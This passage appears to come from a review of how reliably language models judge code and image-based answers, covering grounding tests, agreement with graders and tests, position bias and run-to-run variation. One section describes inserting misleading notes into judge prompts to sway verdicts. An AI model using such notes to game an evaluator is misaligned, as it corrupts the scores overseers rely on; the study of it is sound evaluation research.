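4. It evaluates the answers on the given criteria.
5. It gives the scores.

Without any training, this prompt raised Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B's accuracy from 62.4% to 66.2% on judging edited images, and from 53.4% to 55.1% on judging answers that require reasoning about images. Each test used 500 pairs, so the 1.7-point gain on reasoning could easily be due to chance. InfiBench-V's prompt has GPT-4o look at the screenshot first but doesn't require a written description of it. Adding that step would take little extra compute and would let people check whether the judge had read the error message correctly.

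The team also trained this model to follow the five steps. The resulting judge, MJ1, scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, slightly above Gemini 3 Pro's 76.3%. Three of that benchmark's four parts involve judging images that models have generated or edited. The fourth part, reasoning about images, is closest to judging answers about a screenshot, and there Gemini 3 Pro led MJ1 by 79.5% to 76.4%. GPT-4o got only 51.9% on this part, barely better than guessing, while GPT-5 got 70.2%. InfiBench-V scores from GPT-4o should therefore be treated with particular caution when they depend on the screenshot.

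### Whether a low grounding score proves that a judge is blind

Grounding means basing a verdict on the image. Some tests measure it by editing a small part of the image and checking whether the verdict changes. In *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge*, Khanbayov and Kurban (2026) argue that people misread these tests, because a judge can fail one and still use the image.

Suppose a chart has a bar with a height of 30, and an answer's reasoning wrongly puts it at 40. The tester edits the chart so that the bar really is 40 high, which makes the reasoning correct. A judge that uses the chart should now change its verdict. To allow for judges that react to any disturbance, the tester also saves the original image again without changing its content. The grounding score is

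G = F − N,

where F is the share of verdicts that change after the edit and N is the share that change after the harmless resaving. A judge that never looks gets 0. But so does a judge that looks and fails to register the edit.

Khanbayov and Kurban therefore add a detection test on the original image. The judge scores two versions of the reasoning, one correct and one with a false claim about the image. The detection rate D is the share of pairs in which the correct version scores higher. If the two versions sound equally plausible, a judge that ignores the image can't exceed 50% except by chance.

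Under certain assumptions, D is the share of original images that the judge reads correctly, and F is the share of edited images that it reads correctly. Their difference is the rate of missed edits:

M = D − F = D − G − N

For example, if the edit changes 45% of verdicts and resaving changes 5%, the grounding score is 0.40. If the judge detects 65% of false claims on the original images, the missed-edit rate is 0.65 − 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.20. Someone who looked only at the grounding score would underestimate how often the judge reads the original image correctly.

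The team tested nine judges on four sets of questions. The table shows averages for five of them.

| Judge | Grounding score | Detection rate | Missed edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.46 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | −0.01 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

In six of the 36 combinations of judge and question set, the grounding score was below 0.20 although the detection rate was above 0.5. The clearest case was Llama 3.2 Vision on the ScienceQA question set, where it detected every false claim but had a grounding score of 0. Someone using only the grounding score would have concluded that the judge ignored the images.

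This is a good reason to run both tests, but it doesn't show that the missed edits were too small to detect. When the team varied the size of the edits to chart bars, larger edits didn't clearly change more verdicts for three of the four judges, and changed barely more for the fourth. A judge may also detect an edit but keep its verdict because it gives more weight to the answer or its own expectations, and the formula counts this as a missed edit too. A high detection rate therefore proves that a judge can detect edits, but the judge may still fail to act on what it detects. The clearest case also rests on only 22 questions.

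The objection is much weaker against the other tests, because replacing an image with a black one, or a financial report with an elephant, is a large change. GPT-5.1's low Bias-Deviation therefore needs another explanation. Park and colleagues changed the answer and left the image alone, which is essentially the detection test that Khanbayov and Kurban recommend.

Khanbayov and Kurban make a separate criticism that does apply to black images. A judge can react to a missing picture without checking the content of one that is there. The four proprietary judges in their study changed their verdicts in 77% of cases when the image was blank, but in only 57% when it was the wrong image. In *MM-JudgeBias*, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 reacted more strongly to a wrong image. Kumar and colleagues similarly found that an untrained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B gave less consistent verdicts when the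 image was wrong than when it was blank. The studies used different tasks and measures, so the conflict is hard to resolve, but it is a reason to test judges with both blank and wrong images.

A judge can react strongly to the wrong image and still miss false details. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with thinking had a Bias-Deviation of 0.905 for unrelated images. In Khanbayov and Kurban's detection test, it scored correct reasoning above reasoning with a false visual claim only half the time. Equal scores counted as failures, so it wasn't necessarily guessing. A judge of programming answers needs to notice when an answer misquotes an error message, which is more like detecting a false visual claim than recognising an unrelated image.

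### What a test for code answers would need

These studies provide only indirect evidence about InfiBench-V. None of their main tests gives the judge a human-written reference answer, and few of their questions are about code. *MM-JudgeBias* comes closest, with 77 samples involving code or symbols and 89 involving web pages or app screens, but together these make up less than a tenth of its samples. InfiBench-V combines code questions, images and reference answers, but the published check of its scores measured overall agreement with student graders, which doesn't show whether GPT-4o used the screenshots.

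A reference answer gives the judge a reliable account of the cause, so the judge should be less likely to accept a confident but wrong diagnosis. But the judge could also rely less on the screenshot and miss false claims about other details.

The detection test would be easy to adapt. For each question, a programmer could write two versions of a good answer that differ in one claim about the screenshot, such as the line number in an error message. The question's text and the reference must not reveal which number is right. The judge would score both versions with the correct screenshot, with a black image and with a screenshot from another question. A judge that uses the screenshot should score the true version higher only when given the correct screenshot. If it also scores the true version higher with a black image, something in the text must be revealing the number.

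Running the test with and without the reference would show whether the reference makes the judge use the screenshot less. Asking the judge directly for the line number would help distinguish poor vision from anchoring. With 100 questions and no tied scores, a judge that ignored the screenshot would prefer the true version in about 40 to 60 cases, so 80 would be clear evidence that the judge used it.

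## How often judges agree with human graders and with test results

Judges are measured against trusted labels, which can come from experts who grade an answer, tests that run its code, or developers who choose between two answers. These labels measure different things, so a judge can't always agree with all of them. For example, suppose a model writes a short function that crashes on an empty list. It would fail the tests, but an expert might give it 7 out of 10, and a developer whose lists are never empty might prefer it to a longer function that always works.

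### Why human disagreement sets the scale

Human labels contain mistakes, so even a perfect judge wouldn't always match them. Suppose each grader gives the right verdict with probability a, and graders make their mistakes independently. On a yes-or-no question, two graders then agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

because they are either both right or both wrong. In the check of InfiBench-V, the students agreed with each other in 79.33% of cases, which makes a about 0.88. A perfect judge would therefore match a student only about 88% of the time, and InfiBench-V's automatic scores, at 86.07%, came close to that limit. The same 86% would be a poor result on questions where people agree 98% of the time. The assumption of independent mistakes is generous, though, because a fluent wrong answer can fool both the students and GPT-4o.

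### Expert labels

*DevBench* (Kumarappan, Golnari and colleagues, 2026) tested models on code completion, where a model fills in missing code at the cursor. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged each completion, giving up to 5 points each for relevance and helpfulness. The team adjusted the judge's prompt using records of 10,000 completions that developers had accepted, edited or rejected. Three annotators then scored 450 other completions.

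The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.81 with the average human score, ranging from 0.74 for C# to 0.87 for Python. The annotators' intraclass correlation with one another was 0.76. This doesn't mean that the judge did better than the people, because 0.76 compares individual annotators, while 0.81 compares the judge with an average in which individual mistakes partly cancel out. If r is the correlation between two annotators, a fourth annotator's scores should correlate with the average of the other three at about

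r√(3 / (1 + 2r)),

which is 0.83 for r = 0.76. Gemini 2.5 Flash was therefore almost as good as one more annotator. The sample may have helped, because the team deliberately included completions from the whole range of scores, and very good and very bad answers are easy to put in order.

The judge's score differed from the average human score by more than 2 points out of 10 in 50 cases (11%). The judge scored 31 of these too high. In 19 of them it missed subtle logical errors, such as an off-by-one boundary, and in the other 12 it rewarded unnecessary code. It scored the remaining 19 cases too low, usually because it applied a stricter standard for documentation than the annotators did.

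*On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (Crupi, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) tested the same judges on two tasks. In one, the judges rated 1,163 short summaries of Java and Python functions from 1 to 5 on three criteria. Three people also rated each summary. The table shows Krippendorff's alpha, which can be read like kappa but also works with several graders and ordered scales.

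| Criterion | GPT-4-turbo and the median human rating | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Content, Java | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Content, Python | 0.63 | 0.69 |
| Conciseness, Java | 0.40 | 0.58 |
| Conciseness, Python | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| Fluency and clarity, Java | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Fluency and clarity, Python | 0.44 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 Turbo's content scores came closest to those of the human graders, especially for Python. Smaller judges were useless for scoring content. CodeLlama 7B, for example, gave almost every Java summary a 4. GPT-4 Turbo's results are broadly in line with StackEval, where it matched the experts in 84.4% of cases with a reference answer and reasoning.

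### Executed tests

In Crupi and colleagues' other task, judges decided whether functions were correct, given a description but no reference solution. GPT-4-turbo was again the best of eight judges overall, but its kappa with the test results was only 0.21 for Java and 0.10 for Python. It accepted 72% of the Java functions that passed their tests and 50% of those that failed. For Python, it accepted 46% of the functions that passed and 35% of those that failed.

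Such error rates hide most of the difference between models. Suppose one model gets 30% of its Java functions right and another gets 60%. GPT-4-turbo accepts 72% of correct functions and 50% of incorrect ones, so it would accept 57% of the weaker model's functions (0.3 × 72 + 0.7 × 50) and 63% of the stronger model's. The 30-point gap would shrink to 7 points, though such scores can be corrected if the error rates are known.

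Some of the disagreements had causes other than the judges' mistakes. In a sample of faulty functions that the eight judges had wrongly accepted, the team attributed 37% of the errors to missed faults, 32% to missing information about the surrounding code and 27% to ambiguous descriptions. Tests can also be wrong, so before the experiment the team removed 26 Java problems whose tests passed a function that was empty or only returned a fixed value.

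GPT-4-turbo did much better when a program had inserted a random bug into a correct function, rejecting at least 88% of these altered functions. This may partly reflect a tendency to reject any changed code, since it also rejected 21% of harmless rewrites in Java and 36% in Python. But it accepted 50% of the failing Java functions written by models, which suggests that inserted bugs are easier to spot than models' own mistakes. A test that uses only inserted bugs could therefore overstate a judge's accuracy.

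Kumarappan and colleagues also ran the completions in *DevBench*, so the expert labels can be compared directly with test results. The table shows six of the nine models they tested.

| Model | Completions that passed the tests | Gemini 2.5 Flash's average score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 43.5% | 6.11 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 43.3% | 7.71 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.5% | 6.07 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 35.8% | 9.13 |
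| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 32.1% | 9.22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 27.1% | 6.07 |

Across all nine models, the rank correlation between judge scores and test results is only about 0.45. The judge put Mistral Medium 3.5 first, although it came sixth in the tests, and gave GPT-5.5 almost the same score as the much weaker GPT-5.4 Nano. The team attributes the mismatch to the judge scoring relevance and helpfulness, not whether the code worked.

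This explains some of the gap, but probably not all. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed about 45% of the tests in both C++ and JavaScript, yet the judge gave it 9.70 for C++ and 5.42 for JavaScript. Mistral Medium 3.5 scored 9.26 for C#, where none of its completions passed. Those completions also had 0.00 similarity to the reference solutions, so they may have been garbled or lost in processing. Either way, the judge produced an unreliable leaderboard even though it had done almost as well as a fourth annotator on 450 completions.

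### Reasoning models and other judges

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CodeJudgeBench*, compared 26 judges on answers that tests had already sorted into good and bad. They started with 1,055 programming-contest problems published between May 2023 and April 2025, and collected answers from strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A program had to pass every test to count as good. The benchmark has 5,352 pairs, each with one good and one bad answer:

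- In 2,103 pairs, the judge chooses between two programs that try to solve a problem.
- In 2,409 pairs, it sees a faulty program and its error message, and chooses between two repairs.
- In 840 pairs, it chooses between two test cases, only one of which has the right expected output.

The judges couldn't run any code. The prompt for general-purpose judges told them to write their own solution before comparing the answers. Every judge saw each pair in both orders. The table shows average accuracy over the three tasks for nine of the judges; guessing would be right 50% of the time.

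| Judge | Reasoning model? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Yes | 82.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Yes | 79.9% |
| QwQ-32B | Yes | 76.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 65.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 59.1% |
| Prometheus-14B | No | 57.0% |
| Self-Taught-70B | No | 56.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | No | 54.8% |

Reasoning models work through a problem at length and check their own steps before they answer. All 17 in the comparison were more accurate than the nine other judges, scoring 62.6% to 82.1% against 52.9% to 59.1%. Special training as a judge didn't make up for the lack of reasoning. Qwen3-8B beat two larger models trained for judging, Prometheus-14B and Self-Taught-70B.

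Reasoning may not explain the whole gap, because the reasoning models also tend to be newer. A fairer comparison is between two 32-billion-parameter judges derived from Qwen2.5. The one trained to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 scored 67.7%, while the one trained on code scored 57.2%. GPT-4o wasn't among the 26 judges. Because it isn't a reasoning model, its accuracy on similar pairs might be low, although in InfiBench-V it has a reference answer to help it.

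Amin, Watanobe and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation*, tested newer judges on 517 programs from a contest that allowed participants to use AI. Each judge received the problem and the code, usually with some of the participant's earlier conversation with an AI tool, and estimated the probability that the contest system had accepted the program. The team measured ROC-AUC, the probability that a judge gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen accepted program than to a randomly chosen rejected one. The score is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ordering.

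DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 0.92, GPT-5.2 0.82, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.77 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 0.70. These differences partly reflect the models' settings. DeepSeek V4 Flash took about 80 seconds per program and GPT-5.2 less than two, so GPT-5.2 probably did little reasoning. The judges also had to identify programs that were too slow, because 147 of the 359 rejected programs exceeded the time limit. The problem text made a large difference. In an earlier run, when the judges received only an identifier for each problem, GPT-5.2 scored about 0.53, close to guessing.

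The team then inserted single defects into accepted programs, for example by storing a number in a type too small for it, and made harmless edits for comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 separated the defects from the harmless edits better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, scoring 0.84 against 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance, although it had been no better than Gemini at predicting the contest results. DeepSeek V4 Flash, which predicted results best, changed its estimate noticeably after 27 of 180 harmless edits, compared with 1 of 129 for Claude. The best judge for ranking programs may therefore be a poor choice for checking whether one changed line matters.

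### Developers' preferences

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, asked 13 judges to predict which of two AI suggestions a developer had chosen. The suggestions were code completions, edits developers had requested, and chat answers. As a human baseline, annotators judged 30 examples of each kind, and the team compared their majority verdict with the developer's choice. The table shows the best judge in each setting, counting only pairs where the judge made the same choice when the order of the suggestions was reversed.

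| Setting | Best judge | Judge's accuracy | Human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completions | Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.1% | 83.3% |
| Edits | Skywork Critic 70B | 56.1% | 66.7% |
| Chat | Atla Selene 1 70B | 67.4% | 70.0% |

The judges were therefore only 6 to 18 points above chance. People found the task hard too, and a third of their majority verdicts on edits differed from the developer's choice. But with 30 examples, a human result of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 points, so the small gap for chat is weak evidence of a real difference.

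Leaving out inconsistent verdicts also makes some judges look better than they are. Atla Selene 1 chose correctly in both orders in only 24.4% of all chat pairs, which implies that its score of 67.4% covers little more than a third of them. GPT-5 mini scored almost as high, at 65.6%, on about 88% of the pairs, so it seems the more useful judge.

To explain the disagreements, the team had a model list the differences between paired answers, then merged its list with criteria written by annotators. A model marked which answer in each pair was better on each criterion. The team then fitted one statistical model to the developers' choices and one to each judge's, and compared the weights of the criteria.

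Judges and developers weighted eight criteria significantly differently. For completions, the judges gave more weight than developers did to whether the code did its job and less to its clarity. In chat, the judges tended to reward generic explanations, while developers preferred solutions that fitted their own context. The method shows only which differences between answers correlate with a choice, and the model that marked the answers may have made mistakes. A judge that gives more weight to working code than developers do could agree less with their preferences but more with tests, which isn't a fault if the aim is to find out whether answers work.

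### Web pages and rubric trees

In *WebDevJudge*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) studied preferences between web pages that models had built on request, such as a form for book reviews. They first had two experts reassess 100 pairs from a public website where users vote for the better page. The experts could choose either page or call a tie. They agreed with each other on 65% of the pairs and with the original user on only 53%.

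To get more consistent labels, the team used rubric trees, which break the request into three branches: whether the page fulfils the user's intention, how good it looks before anyone uses it, and how it behaves when someone does. Each branch ends in yes-or-no checks, and their results combine into a score for the branch and then for the whole page. For the review form, one check could be whether a submitted review appears on the page. In a trial on 50 pairs, the experts' agreement rose to 92% with human-written trees. For the final set of 654 pairs, a model wrote the trees and agreement was 89.7%.

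The best judges, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, matched these labels in 66.1% of cases, while people matched them in 84.8%. GPT-4o reached 64.4%. A judge that always picked the same page would match 39%. The rubric trees hardly helped the judges compare two pages. Six judges averaged 65.0% with the trees and 63.7% without any criteria.

A shared checklist makes people answer the same narrower question and can leave out things that users care about, so the higher human agreement doesn't prove that the labels are closer to what users want. The labels are more consistent than the original votes, but they are closer to expert grades than to user preferences.

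The judges received the code for both pages and, if they accepted images, screenshots as well. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 66.1% to 65.0% without the screenshots, and to 57.3% without the code. The code may have been more useful because a single screenshot can't show what happens after a click.

Judges also took requirements too literally. One check required a row for rating the "Demonstration", but the page labeled that row "Presentation". A human accepted it, as the instructions allowed, but the model judge didn't.

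A judge that could operate the page was no more accurate overall than one that read only the code. On 502 separate checks of whether a page could perform a task, GPT-4.1 read the code, while UI-TARS-1.5, a model that controls a screen, tried the task. Both were right 75.1% of the time. GPT-4.1 recognised 90.0% of the tasks that worked, but 27.9% of the tasks it approved didn't work. UI-TARS-1.5 recognised only 70.3%, often because it failed to operate the page properly, but just 17.6% of its approvals were wrong. Because they made different errors, combining the two might work better than using either alone.

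### Comparing two answers or scoring one

The 2024 study *MLLM-as-a-Judge*, which supplied one set of pairs for the BIRCH experiments, found that multimodal judges such as GPT-4V agreed closely with people when comparing two answers, but gave scores that differed widely from people's. Later results on code show a similar pattern. In *WebDevJudge*, GPT-4o matched the labels 64.4% of the time when it compared two pages, but only 56.0% when it scored each page separately and the team compared the scores.

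Jiang, Chen and colleagues found that tied scores were the main reason. They had judges score each program separately, from 1 to 5, then checked whether the good program in each pair got the higher score. The last column shows what accuracy would be if a coin toss decided the ties.

| Judge | Accuracy when comparing | Good program scored higher | Bad program scored higher | Tie | Separate scores, with coin tosses |
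|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 76.9% | 46.1% | 7.3% | 46.6% | 69.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 74.9% | 39.5% | 11.4% | 49.2% | 64.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.4% | 45.5% | 7.6% | 46.9% | 68.9% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 65.9% | 27.1% | 16.6% | 56.3% | 55.2% |

Even with tied scores broken at random, comparing two answers directly was more accurate than scoring them separately, by between 3.5 and about 11 points. But QwQ-32B was right in 86% of the pairs where it gave the answers different scores, so its scores were fairly reliable when they differed, and a tie often meant that it had failed to detect a difference.

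A finer scale helps only if the judge uses the extra values. Amin and colleagues let judges give any probability from 0 to 1, but Gemini 2.5 Pro used only 10 different values and gave 35% of the programs exactly 1.00. InfiBench-V's 50-point scales may be similarly coarse in practice, since all the published scores for the Terminal, Ruby and Flutter answers are multiples of five.

Yes-or-no checks are a better remedy. When six judges in *WebDevJudge* scored pages one at a time, replacing five-point scales with rubric trees of yes-or-no checks raised their average agreement from 55.8% to 60.8%. Such checks are useful for benchmarks like InfiBench-V that need a separate score for each answer.

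### What average agreement hides

A judge can have a high average because most of the cases are easy. Jiang, Chen and colleagues sorted their pairs of programs into easy, medium and hard. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly in 98.9% of the easy pairs and 62.2% of the hard ones. These figures exaggerate the effect, because the team defined hard pairs as those that many of the strongest judges got wrong. Even if all errors were random, this sorting would produce a group with low accuracy.

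Sorting the pairs by the model that wrote the programs avoids this circularity. When the judges saw only the code, Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 90.5% of the pairs written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet correctly, but only 72.9% of the pairs it had written itself. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similar gap as a judge (87.4% against 69.0%), so Gemini judging its own work doesn't fully explain the difference. A likely reason is that Gemini 2.5 Pro makes subtler mistakes. If so, a judge's accuracy will fall as the models it grades improve, and tests on older answers will overestimate its accuracy on newer ones.

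Errors also add up when a judge has to pick one answer from several. In another test, the team collected five programs for each problem, and the judge had to prefer a correct program to every incorrect one. Gemini 2.5 Pro did this in 81.9% of cases when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had written the programs, but in only 42.5% when Gemini had written them itself.

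## Effects of order, prompt wording and repeated runs

A judge can change its verdict on the same question and answers when two answers are swapped or an irrelevant remark is added to the prompt. Sometimes the verdict changes even when the judge receives exactly the same prompt again.

### The swap test

Position bias is a change of verdict caused only by the order in which the judge sees the material. To measure it in pairwise judging, researchers run every pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. Suppose a judge gives these results on 100 pairs:

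| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| The same answer wins in both orders | 78 |
| Whichever answer comes first wins | 18 |
| Whichever answer comes second wins | 4 |

The verdict flips on 22 pairs, 18 in favour of the first answer and 4 in favour of the second. If the judge were merely unstable, about half of the flips would go each way, and a split at least this uneven would happen only about 0.4% of the time. The judge is therefore consistently biased towards the first answer.

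A simple model separates the judge's bias towards the first answer from its random inconsistency. Suppose the judge always picks the first answer on some pairs and chooses at random in each order on others. Half of the pairs judged at random would get the same winner twice, a quarter would flip towards the first answer and a quarter towards the second. The 4 flips towards the second answer then imply 16 pairs judged at random, which also account for 4 of the 18 flips towards the first. Under this model, position alone decided the other 14, and 8 of the 78 stable verdicts were due to chance.

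If a judge favours one position, a model whose answers always appear there can gain an unfair advantage. Random changes in verdicts don't favour either model, but they make small differences between models harder to detect. *Judging the Judges* (2024) therefore separately examines whether a judge repeats its verdict on an identical prompt, whether it picks the same winner after the answers swap places, and whether its changed verdicts favour one position.

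### Order effects on chat answers and code

The best-known early evidence comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). They had GPT-3.5 answer each of 80 chat questions twice to produce pairs of very similar answers, then ran the swap test on three judges. Some rows don't add up to 100% because some of the judges' replies had the wrong format.

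| Judge | Same winner in both orders | First answer wins | Second answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.0% | 30.0% | 5.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.2% | 50.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude v1 | 23.8% | 75.0% | 0.0% |

Claude v1's result was partly due to the assistants' names in the prompt. When the team renamed the two assistants, its share of stable verdicts rose to 56.2% and most of the remaining flips favoured the second answer, so it had apparently been biased towards the name "Assistant A". Wording also affected GPT-4, whose share of stable verdicts fell from 65.0% to 51.2% when the prompt asked for a score for each answer instead of a winner.

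This was a hard test because the answers were similar. When GPT-4 compared answers from GPT-3.5 with those from the much weaker LLaMA-13B, 98.8% of its verdicts stayed the same after the order was swapped, compared with 67.5% when the other model was Claude v1. Order therefore matters most between models of similar quality, which are the ones a leaderboard most needs to separate. Verdicts were more stable on coding questions (86%) than on writing questions (42%), although the judge is not identified for these two figures. But Zheng and colleagues warn that judges can be confidently wrong about code.

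Soumik's (2026) conclusion in *Judging the Judges* that position bias has become negligible is too strong, because it rests on a test with identical answers, which are easy to recognise as a tie. Five judges, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, compared 50 such pairs, and their preference for either position was at most 0.04 on a scale where 1 means always choosing the same position. Judges from 2023 also called identical answers a tie, yet they often changed their verdict on merely similar answers when the order was swapped. In *MM-JudgeBias*, Lee and colleagues ran a swap test on multimodal judges and found that sensitivity to order varied widely among them.

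Jiang and colleagues found that a judge's accuracy in *CodeJudgeBench* could differ by up to 14 points depending on whether the good answer came first or second. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and RM-R1-32B, an open model trained for judging, favoured the second answer on all three tasks. Qwen3-32B favoured the first when it compared programs and the second when it compared repairs. Order affected Gemini 2.5 Pro the least.

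The judge in the 100-pair example would also have a 14-point gap, because it would get 18 pairs right only when the good answer came first and 4 only when it came second. A 14-point gap can therefore mean 22 flips or more. A judge with no gap could still flip often if its flips went equally in both directions.

Position bias may lower a judge's accuracy more when it has to make several comparisons. AceReason-Nemotron-14B and Qwen3-14B were about equally accurate on single pairs of programs (72.9% and 72.4%). But in the benchmark's test with five programs per problem, AceReason succeeded in 29.9% of cases with programs by Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Qwen3-14B in 37.2%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to AceReason's position bias.

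### Irrelevant notes in the prompt

In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) used the *CodeJudgeBench* pairs to test the effect of prompt wording. They prompted the judge to write its own solution, compare both answers with it and pick a winner. They then added one of 11 kinds of short note, each meant to favour the first answer, and left the code unchanged. One note described the first answer as a refined revision and the second as the original draft. Another claimed that 90% of developers had preferred the first answer's style.

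The table shows the accuracy of two small judges on pairs of programs, depending on whether the right answer came first or second.

| Note about the first answer | Qwen3-4B, right answer first / second | Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, right answer first / second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% / 75.4% | 61.0% / 44.3% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% / 66.9% | 92.6% / 8.4% |
| Refined revision | 76.7% / 65.5% | 86.9% / 16.8% |
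| Extended, highly detailed | 57.6% / 80.2% | 30.4% / 72.1% |

Without a note, Qwen3-4B leaned towards the second answer and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B towards the first. The first two notes pushed both judges towards the first answer. The note about detail, which the team had intended as praise, pushed them away from that answer.

The extreme results for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B are less alarming because its accuracy averaged only 52.6% over the two orders even without a note, so it had little else to base its verdicts on. The results for Qwen3-4B are more useful. Its accuracy averaged about 71.5% with or without the note on tone, but the note raised or lowered accuracy by about 9 points depending on which answer was right. However, Qwen3-4B gave a usable verdict on only 44% of the pairs in all three tasks, and the accuracy figures exclude the rest.

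Zhao and colleagues also measured the probability Qwen2.5-Coder-3B gave each verdict. On one hard problem where the first answer was right, it gave the correct verdict a probability of 1.2%. The note on tone raised this to 70.7% and reversed the verdict. On an easy problem where the second answer was right, the same note lowered the correct verdict's probability from 97.7% to 59.4% but didn't change the verdict.

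The team also tested a GPT model, whose version they don't specify, but only with the right answer first. Its largest drop was on choosing between test cases, where accuracy fell from 77.46% to 60.96% after a note said that the first answer contained "rich formatting and engaging trivia". (The paper's introduction gives the lower figure as 62.51%, but in the results table that number belongs to a note naming a well-known model as the author.)

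A more serious problem is that the published change in overall accuracy is the same for the GPT judge as for Qwen3-4B, to two decimal places, in all 33 combinations of note and task. For instance, the note on tone adds 8.88 points for both judges on pairs of programs. Two different models would almost never match this closely, so the table probably contains an error. Until someone explains the match, the GPT results are poor evidence that such notes affect stronger judges.

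### Order effects when the judge sees one answer

InfiBench-V's judge, GPT-4o, scores one answer at a time, so the order of competing answers can't affect its scores. The order of the prompt still could, because the reference answer comes after the candidate. GPT-4o may assess the candidate before taking the reference into account. If the reference came first, it might check the candidate for the reference's points. Scoring a sample of answers in both orders would show whether the scores change.

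*Retrieval-Augmented Agentic Rubric Generation for Reliable Medical Response Evaluation* (2026) addresses a similar risk by judging each pair in both orders. The judge scores a reference and a candidate against a weighted checklist, then scores them again with their positions reversed, and the team averages the two differences in score. If the reference deserves 8 points and the candidate 6, but coming first adds a point, the differences are 9 − 6 = 3 and 8 − 7 = 1, which average to the correct 2.

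A judge may also prefer score descriptions in certain positions in the rubric, because choosing between descriptions of scores 1 to 5 is similar to answering a multiple-choice question. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* with six open-weight judges on chat answers, stories and news summaries. They put the five descriptions in ten different orders, so that every score appeared equally often in every position. A judge without position bias would then choose each position 20% of the time.

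On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last place 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B chose the first place more often (27.8%) than the last (16.8%), while GPT-OSS-120B stayed close to 20%. In a rubric ordered from 1 to 5, Gemma's bias toward the last place would probably raise its scores. For five of the six judges, the bias was weakest with three or five options and stronger with two or nine, so switching to yes-or-no items wouldn't necessarily remove it.

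These biases can affect which answer gets the highest score. For prompts with four candidate answers, Xu and colleagues compared scores from the usual order with averages over the ten orders. The top-rated answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the dataset. Some of these changes may be unimportant, because whole-number scores often tie and averaging breaks the ties.

The order of criteria can also affect scores. InfiBench-V doesn't list score options, but its prompt asks for both correctness and completeness. When Xu and colleagues changed the order of criteria, a criterion's average score on a five-point scale differed by 0.21 to 0.53 points between its best and worst positions in the list. The largest difference was 0.80, for Qwen3.5-9B, which is a fifth of the scale's range. These judges had to give scores without explanation, so the effect may be smaller for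 GPT-4o, which has to justify its scores first in InfiBench-V.

### Repeated runs

Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of likely ones, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, a model should always choose the most likely word, but the output of a model accessed through a company's interface can still vary. Zhao and colleagues list hidden sampling, safety filters and processing of the text before or after the model as possible causes. Servers also process many requests together, which can cause small rounding differences that change which of two almost equally likely words is chosen. A different word early in a justification can change the score.

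Zhao and colleagues measured this variation by giving judges the same prompts twice, in separate sessions, at a temperature of 0.6. Qwen3-4B repeated its verdict on 83.6% of the pairs of programs, 91.4% of the repairs and 70.6% of the test cases. The figures for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B were 58.6%, 65.8% and 50.4%. Random verdicts would match 50% of the time. The published figures for the GPT judge are almost the same as Qwen3-4B's, but the problem with the GPT judge's accuracy results makes these figures hard to trust.

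A judge can be consistent but inaccurate. With the note on confident tone, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B repeated its verdict on 86.1% of program pairs, up from 58.6%, but the note also made it choose wrongly in more than 90% of cases where the right answer came second.

Averaging over runs reduces random error but leaves systematic error, which is the same in every run. If b is the systematic error, s the standard deviation between runs and k the number of runs, the typical error of the average is

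√(b² + s²/k).

Suppose an answer deserves 70 points, but the judge gives it 80 on average, with a standard deviation of 6. The root-mean-square error is √(100 + 36) = 11.7 points for one run and √(100 + 4) = 10.2 points for the average of nine. Running the judge nine times instead of once therefore reduces the error by only about an eighth, because averaging doesn't remove the 10-point bias.

A benchmark also averages over many questions, which reduces random error even without repeated runs. With 100 questions and one run each, a standard deviation of 6 points per answer adds only about 0.6 points of uncertainty to a model's overall score. Repeated runs, such as the five SWE-QA uses for every answer, are therefore more useful for judging individual answers than for ranking models.

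Taking a majority vote over repeated runs makes a judge's usual verdict more likely, whether or not that verdict is right. If a judge gives its usual verdict 90% of the time, a majority of three runs will give that verdict 97% of the time. On a close case where the usual verdict appears only 55% of the time, a majority of three raises this to just 57%.

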